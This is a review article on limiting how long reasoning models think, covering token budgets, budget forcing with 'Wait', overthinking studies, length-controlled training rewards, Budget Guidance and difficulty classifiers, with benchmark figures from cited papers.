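# Limiting how long AI models reason: token budgets, early stopping and the charge of human bias

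## Reasoning tokens, test-time scaling and overthinking

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, and the working is usually much longer than the answer. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, made this approach famous, and the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic now work this way. Longer working tends to raise accuracy on hard questions, but it takes more time and money, and past some point it stops helping. Researchers and companies have therefore built many methods for limiting it. They disagree about which limits make sense, and some object that the usual ones are based on what people find hard and ignore what the model can do.

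### From question to answer

Suppose somebody asks a reasoning model for 17 times 6. It might write the following (the example is invented, but the pattern is typical):

1. I need 17 times 6.
2. Ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42.
3. 60 plus 42 is 102.
4. Let me check another way. Twenty sixes are 120 and three sixes are 18.
5. 120 minus 18 is 102, so that agrees.

These five lines are the reasoning trace. After line 5, the model produces the end-of-thinking token, a special token that closes the trace, and then answers that 17 times 6 is 102. Many services hide the trace or show only a summary, so the user may see only the answer.

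The same network writes the reasoning trace and the final response in the same way, and the end-of-thinking token is one more item in its vocabulary, with some probability of coming next at every step. Reasoning models normally end their traces by generating this token, as *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains, but the software running the model can also insert it early or block it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes an experiment that blocked the token until the trace reached an exact length and then let it through, after which the model wrote its final response.

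So a trace can end anywhere and the model will still answer. If the software closes the example after line 3, the model has everything it needs. If the software closes it after line 2, the model has one addition left to do in the answer phase, which it will probably manage. If the software closes it after line 1, the model has only the question to work from.

Reasoning of this length is partly a by-product of training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces the template that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. The template instructs the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding right answers without showing it any worked solutions. The average response grew longer as training went on.

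### Accuracy as a curve

Test-time scaling means raising accuracy by using more computation when the model answers, rather than during training. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sampling many answers and choosing among them, searching a tree of partial solutions, revising an answer over several rounds, and writing one long chain of reasoning. Limits on reasoning length apply to this last method.

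Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define the scaling curve as

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\left[U_x(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi))\right]$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $x$ a question, $\hat{o}_B$ the system's output within that budget, $\xi$ the randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and $U_x$ the output's score. When every answer is either right or wrong, $G(B)$ is the expected accuracy at budget $B$. In what follows, a token budget is a maximum or target number of reasoning tokens set before the trace is complete. The definition of $G(B)$ does not require it to rise with $B$, and Hariri and colleagues point out that the term "scaling" does not guarantee that it will.

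In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They measured accuracy with no reasoning and with the full reasoning trace.

| Question set | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, full trace | Average trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
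| AIME (competition mathematics) | 13% | 67% | 13,121 |
| MATH500 (easier competition mathematics) | 69% | 95% | 3,678 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37% | 63% | 5,668 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26% | 62% | 10,659 |
| Average | 36% | 72% | 8,281 |

Reasoning doubles average accuracy, and the models gained a little over four percentage points per thousand tokens on average, but the gains are uneven. Guan and colleagues found that early stretches of each trace raised accuracy more often than they lowered it. Later stretches mostly left accuracy unchanged, and when they did change it, losses became more common relative to gains. For deciding when to stop, what the next thousand tokens will add matters more than the average gain per token so far.

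### Why length matters

Providers charge for reasoning tokens at the output price, even when customers cannot see them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. At the Fable price, a 10,000-token trace costs 40 cents and a 200-token answer costs less than one cent. Reasoning often makes up most of the bill. It accounted for 312 of 348 output tokens in a sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, and 1,024 of 1,186 in one in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. OpenAI puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

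Long traces also make users wait, because a model has to generate tokens in order, each depending on the ones before it. At 100 tokens a second, for example, a 10,000-token trace takes 100 seconds. People will pay to shorten the wait. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to two and a half times as quick, at double the price. Long traces can also affect other users, because providers run many customers' requests on the same chips and an unfinished trace takes up memory until it ends.

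The reasoning trace and the answer usually share one cap on output tokens. If a customer sets the cap too low, the trace can use all of it, and the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no visible answer. OpenAI advises people who are new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps, and underthinking is stopping before doing the work a correct answer needs. Lines 4 and 5 of the multiplication example look like overthinking to a reader who knows that 102 is right, but like a sensible check to one who doesn't. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from this difference in what readers know.

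*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) made overthinking a research topic. Chen, Xu and colleagues asked a range of models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The reasoning models used on average about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary language models (1,953% more) to reach the same answer. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 901 tokens containing thirteen separate solutions, the first of which gave the right answer within 39 tokens. After that the model split the addition into smaller steps, imagined counting objects, checked by subtraction, set up an equation, converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the result. Several of the thirteen solutions repeated earlier ones.

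Because a trick question is weak evidence, Chen and colleagues also tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from primary-school sums to high-school competitions. When a response contained a correct answer anywhere, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time and generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. Both models wrote more rounds of solutions for easy competition problems than for hard ones, though total length increased with difficulty.

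The benefit of longer reasoning depended heavily on the problems. On the primary-school set, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.1% with 845 tokens per question, against 95.6% with 166 tokens for Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model. On the competition set, R1 scored 96.4% with about 2,700 tokens, and Llama 75.4% with about 550. The models were trained differently, so length does not explain the whole difference, but using about five times as many tokens was worthwhile for a gain of 21 points on the competition set and hardly worthwhile for 1.5 points on the primary-school set.

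Those models are now two years old, and the best commercial systems probably overthink questions like 2 plus 3 less. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude may answer a simple factual question with no thinking at all. Overthinking persists at least in open models, whose traces outsiders can inspect and cut. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues had six models each write sixteen traces for each of 963 questions. They cut every trace about every 256 tokens, ended the reasoning there, and had the model write sixteen answers from each cut. They then found the earliest cut at which the share of right answers was highest. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that cut, and accuracy was 9 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at the peak.

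Both figures are probably too high. A share of right answers estimated from sixteen tries is noisy, and the highest of some thirty such estimates is partly luck. With only four answers per cut the figures are higher, at 74.7% and 11 points, so they would presumably fall further with more than sixteen. The definition also counts the entire trace as overthinking when a model never gets a question right, because its accuracy is flat at zero and the earliest "peak" is the very start. The model hasn't reasoned past a right answer in that case, though some people would still call the label fair for a hopeless attempt.

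*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) gets a lower number by instead measuring the share of tokens that come after the model's trial answer first matches its final answer, right or wrong. That share was between 41% and 52% across five models and five sets of questions. In *DyCon* (2026), the correct answer typically first appeared between a third and half of the way through the reasoning steps. So for open models, roughly half the trace comes after the model reaches its answer.

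*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) separates wasteful overthinking from damaging overthinking by forcing an answer after every line of a trace. It calls overthinking "verbose" when the model keeps the right answer to the end and "harmful" when the model reaches the right answer but finishes on a wrong one. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, showed harmful overthinking on 22% of GPQA questions and 33% of questions from the 2025 AIME. The GPQA figure probably overstates the problem, because the questions are multiple-choice and a trace of 125 lines offers many chances to land on the right letter by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so luck explains much less there.

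Caldarella and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every trace stopped at its first right answer. Qwen3's accuracy on AIME would rise from 58% to 92%. Nobody can build such a system, because deciding when to stop requires the right answer. It is a version of a hindsight oracle, a reference that uses the known answer to pick the shortest tested budget at which the model gets it right. Such oracles help measure the room for improvement but give little indication of how much of it a real method could achieve.

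Underthinking has had less attention. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on hard competition mathematics and found that the models often abandoned a promising approach partway and started another, typically with a word such as "alternatively". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites the study as finding that wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach 418% more often. So a model can underthink even in a very long trace, if it doesn't pursue any approach far enough. The comparison doesn't establish that switching caused the errors, since a model will also try more approaches when a question is beyond its ability.

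Any test of a limit on reasoning therefore needs both easy and hard questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) has a simple half and a hard half. GPT-4o, which produces no reasoning trace, scored 95.3% on the simple half and 9.8% on the hard one, so a method that eliminated reasoning would look excellent if it were tested only on the simple questions.

### Ways to set the length

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy*, blame overthinking on training rewards that discourage risk, which leads models to check their work excessively. They blame underthinking on training that gives models too little incentive to explore. They also criticise the common practice of applying heavy reasoning to every question, however easy. There are four competing views on what to do instead, and Guan and colleagues' classification of current methods covers the first three.

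- A fixed limit gives every trace the same token budget, which software can enforce by budget forcing, that is, by inserting or blocking the end-of-thinking token.
- A limit matched to difficulty relies on a complexity classifier, a component that labels each question before reasoning starts and sets the budget or the mode accordingly.
- Early stopping lets the trace run and ends it when some signal, such as an answer that has ceased to change, suggests that it already suffices.
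- The last view sets length by the model's own record: how often this model succeeds on such questions, and how much working it needed when it did.

The right stopping point varies even among traces for one question. When Guan and colleagues compared pairs of traces that the same model wrote for the same question, the share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average. A limit set before the trace begins can therefore suit one attempt and be wrong for the next.

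"Difficulty" also has two meanings here. Human-judged difficulty is how hard people say a question is, or how hard they find it when they try to answer it. Model-relative difficulty is how hard the question is for a given model. Researchers measure it by the model's success rate or, as Caldarella and colleagues do, by the length of the shortest reasoning with which it succeeds.

The objection that limits carry a "human bias" depends on this distinction. Human bias in this debate means that people's estimates and preferences influence how long a model reasons. For example, someone might set a small budget because they guess that a question is easy or because they like short answers. The term does not refer here to prejudice against social groups, its usual meaning in discussions of AI, or to the errors of judgement that psychologists call bias.

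## The case for a fixed limit on reasoning tokens

The simplest way to control reasoning length is to set one token limit for every trace, whatever the question. A fixed limit guarantees a maximum length, which cleverer methods can't do on their own. It also takes so little computation that those methods are worth using only if their benefits justify the extra computation. The drawback is that one limit will be far too generous for 2 plus 3 and may be too small for a competition problem.

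With a fixed limit, the operator knows the worst case in advance. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues timed open models on a single Nvidia chip and found that waiting time rises linearly with the number of tokens a model writes, while the length of the question makes almost no difference. A cap on tokens is therefore a cap on time as well as on cost. A method that decides when to stop by monitoring the trace can't guarantee this, because the stopping signal may never appear in some traces, so in practice it also needs a fixed limit.

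Some uses depend on a guaranteed limit. Sun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system, which has to choose an action within a set time. Another example, from *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), is trip planning, where a quick, useful partial plan is often worth more than an exhaustive one.

A generous limit also reduces accuracy very little. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped the open model Qwen3-14B's reasoning at set points on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The model got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% with a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048, 76.6% with 8,192 and 76.8% with no limit. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but they can measure a curve like this one on a sample of questions with known answers and choose from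 it. Some methods also certify the choice against a target error rate.

A fixed limit can help when a model gets stuck. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that their model sometimes fell into an endless loop. Capping its reasoning at about 30,000 tokens forced it to guess, which gained two more correct answers on MATH500 and two on GPQA.

A fixed limit needs no training and no detector, so it is the natural baseline for more complicated methods. Halving the number of tokens at the same accuracy means little if a fixed limit would have done the same.

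### Cutting the trace at the limit

The *s1* paper introduced budget forcing in early 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, and trained it for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. They then controlled the length of its reasoning from outside:

1. The software counts reasoning tokens as the model writes them.
2. If the count reaches the maximum, the software adds the end-of-thinking token and, optionally, the words "Final Answer:". The model then gives its best answer so far.
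3. If the model is about to end its reasoning before a chosen minimum, the software blocks the end-of-thinking token and adds "Wait". The model carries on from there.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate tools with very different track records. Step 2 is the fixed limit itself, and it always works in the narrow sense that the trace never exceeds the maximum.

Sun and colleagues capped the whole output and stopped the reasoning 25 tokens before the cap to leave room for the answer. Their software then added "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:", a phrase the prompt had already explained, and the model used the remaining 25 tokens to answer. They tested this on 30 open models with primary-school and competition mathematics questions. At tight limits, it did better than simply cutting off the output at the limit, on both sets of questions and with all three styles of prompt.

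Under a fixed token limit, scores can depend heavily on the prompt. Sun and colleagues compared the usual step-by-step prompt with one that asked for a quick answer first and a check afterwards. With 150 tokens per primary-school question, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 56.3% with the step-by-step prompt and 88.8% with the answer-first prompt. A model that guesses first has already given an answer when it runs out of tokens. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing, because they begin with a long reasoning trace whatever the prompt asks for.

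Tight limits also changed which model was best. On primary-school questions with limits between 100 and 400 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 beat the 14-billion-parameter version, apparently because its solutions were about 14% shorter. On competition problems, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model beat reasoning models of the same size at limits up to about 1,000 tokens. These are 2024 and early 2025 models tested mostly on mathematics, so the particular rankings are out of date. But anyone who works to a strict limit should probably still test models at that limit, since scores with unlimited reasoning can mislead.

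### What a rising curve proves

Muennighoff and colleagues published a graph in which the accuracy of their model, s1, rose with the number of reasoning tokens, and described it as the first open reproduction of the test-time scaling that OpenAI had shown for o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, objected that almost any model will produce such a graph under a limit. Wu tested four models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, lowering the maximum length step by step. Accuracy rose with the limit in all four, including two Qwen2.5 models that had no training on long reasoning. One of these was the model from which s1 was made, and it scored badly even at its highest limit.

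A simplified model shows why. Suppose that question $i$ needs $n_i$ tokens of working before the model can answer it, and that the model never solves some questions at all, so that for those $n_i$ is infinite. With $N$ questions, accuracy at limit $B$ is

$$A(B) = \frac{\text{number of questions with } n_i \le B}{N}$$

This can only rise with $B$, however good or bad the model is. (Real curves can dip, because models sometimes abandon a right answer.) The curve therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to use extra reasoning well. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy improved as its responses grew longer during training. Those longer responses came with a higher peak, whereas a cap only lowers a model from the peak it already has.

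I think this objection succeeds against the scientific claim and does no harm to the practical one.

Someone choosing a limit can read from the curve how much accuracy they would lose at each one. Wu's results also suggest that cutting long traces does less harm than cutting short ones. The two Qwen2.5 models began to lose accuracy once the limit fell about 100 tokens below what they would otherwise have written, whereas s1 could still answer correctly with a third of its usual output.

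### Making the trace longer with "Wait"

The headline result of *s1* came from extending reasoning traces. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model got 15 right (50%) without budget forcing and 17 right (57%) when the software blocked the end of its reasoning and added "Wait" up to six times. The two extra answers could easily be luck, since Muennighoff and colleagues compared two of their training sets on the same problems and gave a 95% interval of −13 to +20 points for a difference of one problem.

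They also tested whether the word itself mattered. Blocking the end of the trace twice gave these results:

| Text added each time | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace not extended | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" performed best, but it solved only one more AIME problem than "Hmm". The gains flattened at six extensions, and blocking the end of the trace too many times sent the model into repetitive loops.

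Later work has mostly found problems with this half of the method. Wu tested adding "Wait" on five models. The accuracy of s1 rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept switching its answer to the same problem. In an example about whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model started with the wrong answer, corrected it after one "Wait" and returned to the wrong one after the next. Without knowing the right answer, nobody can tell at which "Wait" to stop. Usually, though, the answer stayed the same, matching the original after one "Wait" in 70% to 99% of cases across four models. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would check its work and then repeated it word for word. Making the output more random varied the wording but lowered accuracy in most of the models.

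The effect was also unreliable in other tests. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, tried budget forcing on several model families and report that it helps only in some cases. *Does Thinking More always Help?* found that forcing extra reasoning first improved accuracy and then reduced it, and attributes the decline to more variable answers. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) found a similar problem when it forced small distilled models through more and more rounds of reasoning, and proposes a different way to extend their reasoning.

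None of this is an argument against setting a maximum. Forcing a model to continue and forcing it to stop are different interventions, though they share a name, and someone who only wants to control cost never needs to force a model to continue.

### Asking the model to keep to a budget

In tests, models have not reliably kept to a limit stated in the prompt, such as "use at most 2,000 tokens", though this would be more convenient and would let the model plan accordingly. When Muennighoff and colleagues tried it, the average length stayed within the stated limit at only two of five settings, and accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 40%, against 57% with budget forcing. They concluded that their model could not reliably count tokens, even with training. They also limited the number of steps, with each step worth about 100 tokens, but the model wrote a few long steps or many short ones, so the total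 hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1 has likewise written about 8,000 tokens regardless of the budget in the prompt.

Newer models still do this. In August 2026 Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that asked it to be concise and stated a token limit, which they varied from 512 to 16,384. Traces were 12% to 17% shorter than without the prompt, but the size of the limit made almost no difference. The median trace on GPQA rose only 5%, from 3,741 tokens at the smallest limit to 3,925 at the largest. Only 1.9% of GPQA traces stayed within the smallest limit.

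Carlon and colleagues then used a simple classifier to read the announced limit from the model's internal activity. Its accuracy was about 90% or better at the end of the prompt, but mostly no better than chance once the reasoning began. The model evidently encoded the limit but didn't keep it during the reasoning, at least not in a form that this classifier could find.

Asking the model to reason concisely and to prioritize an early usable answer worked better than giving it a number. With a cut at 512 tokens, the instruction raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from traces that finished before the cut, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs in which neither trace finished, so the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning as well as its length. With a cut at 2,048 tokens, the gain was about one point and could have been due to chance.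 This fits the answer-first result of Sun and colleagues and means that the two simplest tools, a sensible instruction and a hard cut, work well together.

Many services let customers send a limit as a separate setting instead of writing it in the prompt, but that doesn't always produce the requested amount of reasoning either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent 30 short decision problems to several models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used.

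| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The same request had three different effects. Claude stayed within the limit but used only a small part of it when it was large. For GPT-5.1, OpenRouter converted the number into a general effort level, and all three positive limits led to the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limit, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls went over 1,024 tokens. A plot of accuracy against the requested limit may therefore show very little about how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning, and Kraishan recommends always reporting the tokens used.

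This is a good criticism of studies that rely on requested budgets, but a weaker criticism of limits, because no call exceeded Claude's ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are open models, so anyone who runs them on their own machines can cut off their reasoning traces directly.

Kraishan mainly tested whether longer reasoning reduces cognitive biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Across 12,350 calls covering six such biases, no model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, but with so few problems the result falls just short of statistical significance. A low token limit may therefore do less harm on questions of judgement than in mathematics. The evidence is thin because it comes from only 30 problems and from reasoning traces that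 averaged at most about 3,400 tokens per problem.

### Training a model to obey a length

If models don't follow a stated budget by default, developers can train them to. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck did this in *L1* (2025). They added a target length to each training question and used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on both correctness and length. The version that aims at an exact length uses

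$$r = \mathbb{I}(y \text{ is correct}) - \alpha\,\left|n_{\text{target}} - n_y\right|$$

Here $y$ is the model's output, $n_y$ its length in tokens and $n_{\text{target}}$ the requested length. The term $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each token by which the output misses the target. With $\alpha = 0.0003$, a correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0. A correct answer that misses by more than about 3,300 tokens scores below zero, which is worse than a wrong answer of the right length.

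The version that treats the number as a maximum uses

$$r = \mathbb{I}(y \text{ is correct}) \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n_y) + \delta,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$ and the same $\alpha$, a correct answer earns 0.5 if its length equals the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. A wrong answer earns 0. The reward therefore favours short correct answers even when the limit allows longer ones, and a correct answer slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one.

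Companies adopted the method quickly. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a Korean reasoning model trained for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, then about 100 with the maximum-length reward to shorten its reasoning where possible. NAVER Cloud chose length targets from five fixed values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, whereas Aggarwal and Welleck had drawn theirs from between 100 and 4,000. The higher range suits a model that has to handle longer problems.

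A fixed limit works on any model immediately, and training gives up that advantage. A model trained to give shorter traces on request may also have learned only to stop sooner, rather than to reason more efficiently. Carlon and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI with trained settings for low, medium and high effort. These settings don't specify a number of tokens, but they raise the same question.

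Researchers ran each question at a lower effort setting and at high effort, then cut the high-effort trace to the length of the lower-effort one. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from the cut traces. The comparison favours the lower setting because its trace is complete while the high-effort trace is cut off partway, so the gap is not a fair measure of how well each setting reasons per token.

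Carlon and colleagues cut every trace at 512 tokens and grouped the pairs of lower- and high-effort traces by which had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort trace had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points of the lower setting's advantage. Pairs in which neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, with no reliable difference between the settings. Most of the advantage at 512 tokens thus came from stopping sooner, and high effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish. The early answers were also overconfident. In 21% to 36% of the answers from completed lower-effort traces, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% for the matching high-effort traces.

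Stopping sooner may be enough for someone with a deadline. But a lower setting that scores well at a short deadline hasn't been shown to reason better, and comparing methods fairly requires giving each the same number of tokens.

### Steering towards the budget

A hard token limit can cut off a model's reasoning at any point. In a geometry example from *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), budget forcing with a limit of 1,000 tokens ended the trace in the middle of a number, and the model had to state an angle it hadn't worked out. The paper's alternative, Budget Guidance, nudges the model towards shorter reasoning from the start, so that the trace ends naturally near the budget.

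Budget Guidance uses a small second network, the predictor, which estimates how much longer the reasoning will run for each possible next token. The method then combines this estimate with the model's own probabilities:

$$p(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t}, L_t \le \bar{l}-t) \;\propto\; p(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t}) \cdot \Pr(L_t \le \bar{l}-t \mid X, Y_{<t}, Y_t)$$

$X$ is the question, $Y_{<t}$ the trace so far, $Y_t$ the next token, $L_t$ the number of reasoning tokens still to come and $\bar{l}$ the budget. The formula is Bayes' rule. The first factor on the right is the probability the model would give the next token without a budget, and the second is the probability of finishing within the budget after that token.

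In a made-up example, 400 tokens remain, and the model would start its next paragraph with "Wait" 60% of the time and with "So" 40% of the time. The predictor estimates a 20% chance of finishing in time after "Wait" and an 80% chance after "So". Multiplying gives 0.12 and 0.32, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 27% for "Wait" and 73% for "So". The model can still double-check, but it will do so less often as the budget runs down.

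Predicting a full distribution of remaining lengths for every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the predictor outputs only two numbers per token. These set the shape of a standard curve (a Gamma distribution) over the logarithm of the remaining length. The method also intervenes only at the start of each paragraph, where the next token is usually most uncertain. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method added 0.6% to the running time.

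In one example from the paper, the model had to find the asymptotes of a function. With a budget of 300 tokens, it wrote 260, factored the expression and gave the answer. With a budget of 600, it wrote 602, including some musing and two checks of its work, and reached the same answer. On MATH500, at least 75% of traces stayed within the budget, and the median length was close to it. Up to a quarter of traces still exceeded the budget, so anyone who needs a guarantee also needs a hard cutoff as a backup.

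Li and colleagues compared the two methods at similar average lengths, which is the fair test. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 96.2% (4,613) | 73.3% (13,660) | 91.6% (8,740) | 71.7% (9,424) |
| No reasoning | 84.8% | 33.3% | 56.6% | 53.5% |
| Budget forcing | 90.2% (2,545) | 43.3% (4,010) | 77.1% (3,807) | 61.6% (3,712) |
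| Budget Guidance | 93.0% (2,062) | 50.0% (3,981) | 80.7% (3,869) | 65.6% (3,639) |

Budget Guidance scored roughly three to seven points higher on all four sets, and Li and colleagues report a lead of up to 26 points on MATH500 under very tight budgets. Budget forcing seems to do worst when it cuts a model off early. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems under budget forcing and 7 with no reasoning. On GPQA the same model scored 49.0% under Budget Guidance with about 1,700 tokens, nearly matching the 49.1% it reached with 5,800, although the predictor had trained only on mathematics. Both methods still fell far short of full reasoning on the harder mathematics, where they had 4,000 tokens, 10,000 fewer than full reasoning used.

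The improvement requires training the predictor, which took 15 hours on eight H100 chips for the smaller models and 35 hours for a 32-billion-parameter one. The predictor also reads the model's internal activity, so customers of a closed commercial model can't add it themselves. *Mid-Think* (2026) describes a method that needs no training. It reports that an opening "Okay" triggers reasoning in models that can switch reasoning on and off, and that the line breaks after the end-of-thinking token suppress it. A prompt that combines the two produced reasoning traces of intermediate length, which were more accurate for their length than those from fixed token limits or prompt instructions. If this result holds across models, a hard cut will no longer be the best option that needs no training, but it will still be the only one that guarantees a maximum length.

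Li and colleagues also examined their predictor's estimate at the first token of the trace. The predictor estimated longer reasoning for harder problems, both on MATH500 and on programming questions unlike its training data, and when the prompt encouraged long reasoning. Although it was designed to hold every question to a chosen number of tokens, it could roughly identify which questions needed more before the model had done any work on them.

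## The case for sorting questions by difficulty before reasoning begins

Complexity classifiers address the main drawback of a fixed limit. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) write in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a fixed budget "either wastes tokens on trivial inputs or starves hard ones". They and many other researchers propose using a little compute to assess each question before reasoning starts.

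Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DiffAdapt* how much a perfect sorter could gain. They had the open model Qwen3-4B answer each question with almost no reasoning, with full step-by-step reasoning, and with reasoning capped at half the usual token limit. A hindsight oracle then picked the shortest correct response. On MATH500, full reasoning scored 96.2% with 2,662 tokens per question, and the oracle scored 98.0% with 1,279. On AIME 2024, full reasoning scored 60.0% with 10,672 tokens, and the oracle scored 66.7% with 4,429.

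The oracle makes sorting look better than it is, because it gets three attempts at each question and is marked correct if any of them succeeds. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it scored 70.2% against 50.5% for full reasoning, and much of that gap probably comes from lucky guesses. The token savings are more believable, and they explain why so many people have tried to build a real sorter.

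### Asking a model to rate the question

The simplest sorter needs no training. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, tested one on hybrid models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace:

1. The software sends the question to the model with reasoning off or at low effort, and asks for a difficulty rating in at most 256 tokens.
2. The model chooses full reasoning for a "complex" problem, none for a "simple" one, or a budget of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens for a "medium" one. (The options vary slightly between models.)
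3. The software sends the question again in the chosen mode. If it can't parse the rating, it uses full reasoning.

The prompt doesn't define "simple" or "complex", so the rating depends on what the model associates with those words. With Qwen3.5-9B, the judge turned reasoning off for about 60% of MATH500 questions and left it on for 93% of GPQA questions. On GPQA, reasoning raised the model's score only from 53.0% to 54.5% and used five times as many tokens.

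TALE, a method from Tingxu Han and colleagues, has the model estimate how many tokens a question needs, instead of assigning it to a category, and then reason with that estimate as its budget. In the version that Ning and colleagues ran, the guide figures were 100 tokens for a simple question, 500 for a medium one and 1,500 for a hard one. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 13,000 tokens per question, so the estimate can't have worked as a limit. Accuracy was still about ten points higher than with unrestricted reasoning, and token use was 21% lower.

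The same model did just as well when every question came with the same 512-token budget, again gaining about ten points, with 24% fewer tokens. In this test, asking the model to use fewer tokens helped, but the separate estimate for each question added no measurable benefit.

### Learning from the question's wording

A classifier can instead learn from a record of which questions a model gets right. Brown and colleagues built one for primary-school word problems:

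1. A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 100 traces for each of 8,744 problems.
2. The software interrupted each trace every 16 tokens, up to 256, and forced an answer. This gave a curve for each problem showing how often the model was right at each length.
3. Problems in the top fifth for success at 256 tokens became "easy" (above 84%), those in the bottom fifth "hard" (below 18%), and the rest "medium".
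4. A fine-tuned copy of the model learned to predict the label from the text of the problem alone.

The classifier chose the right label for 66.3% of the 1,294 test problems. This is a modest improvement on always answering "medium", which would have scored 59% because 760 of the problems were medium. OpenAI's o4-mini, given three labelled examples, scored 41.6%, though its prompt pushed it to pick the harder label whenever it could argue for one. The example of a hard problem was to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. It was presumably labelled hard because of the small model's failures.

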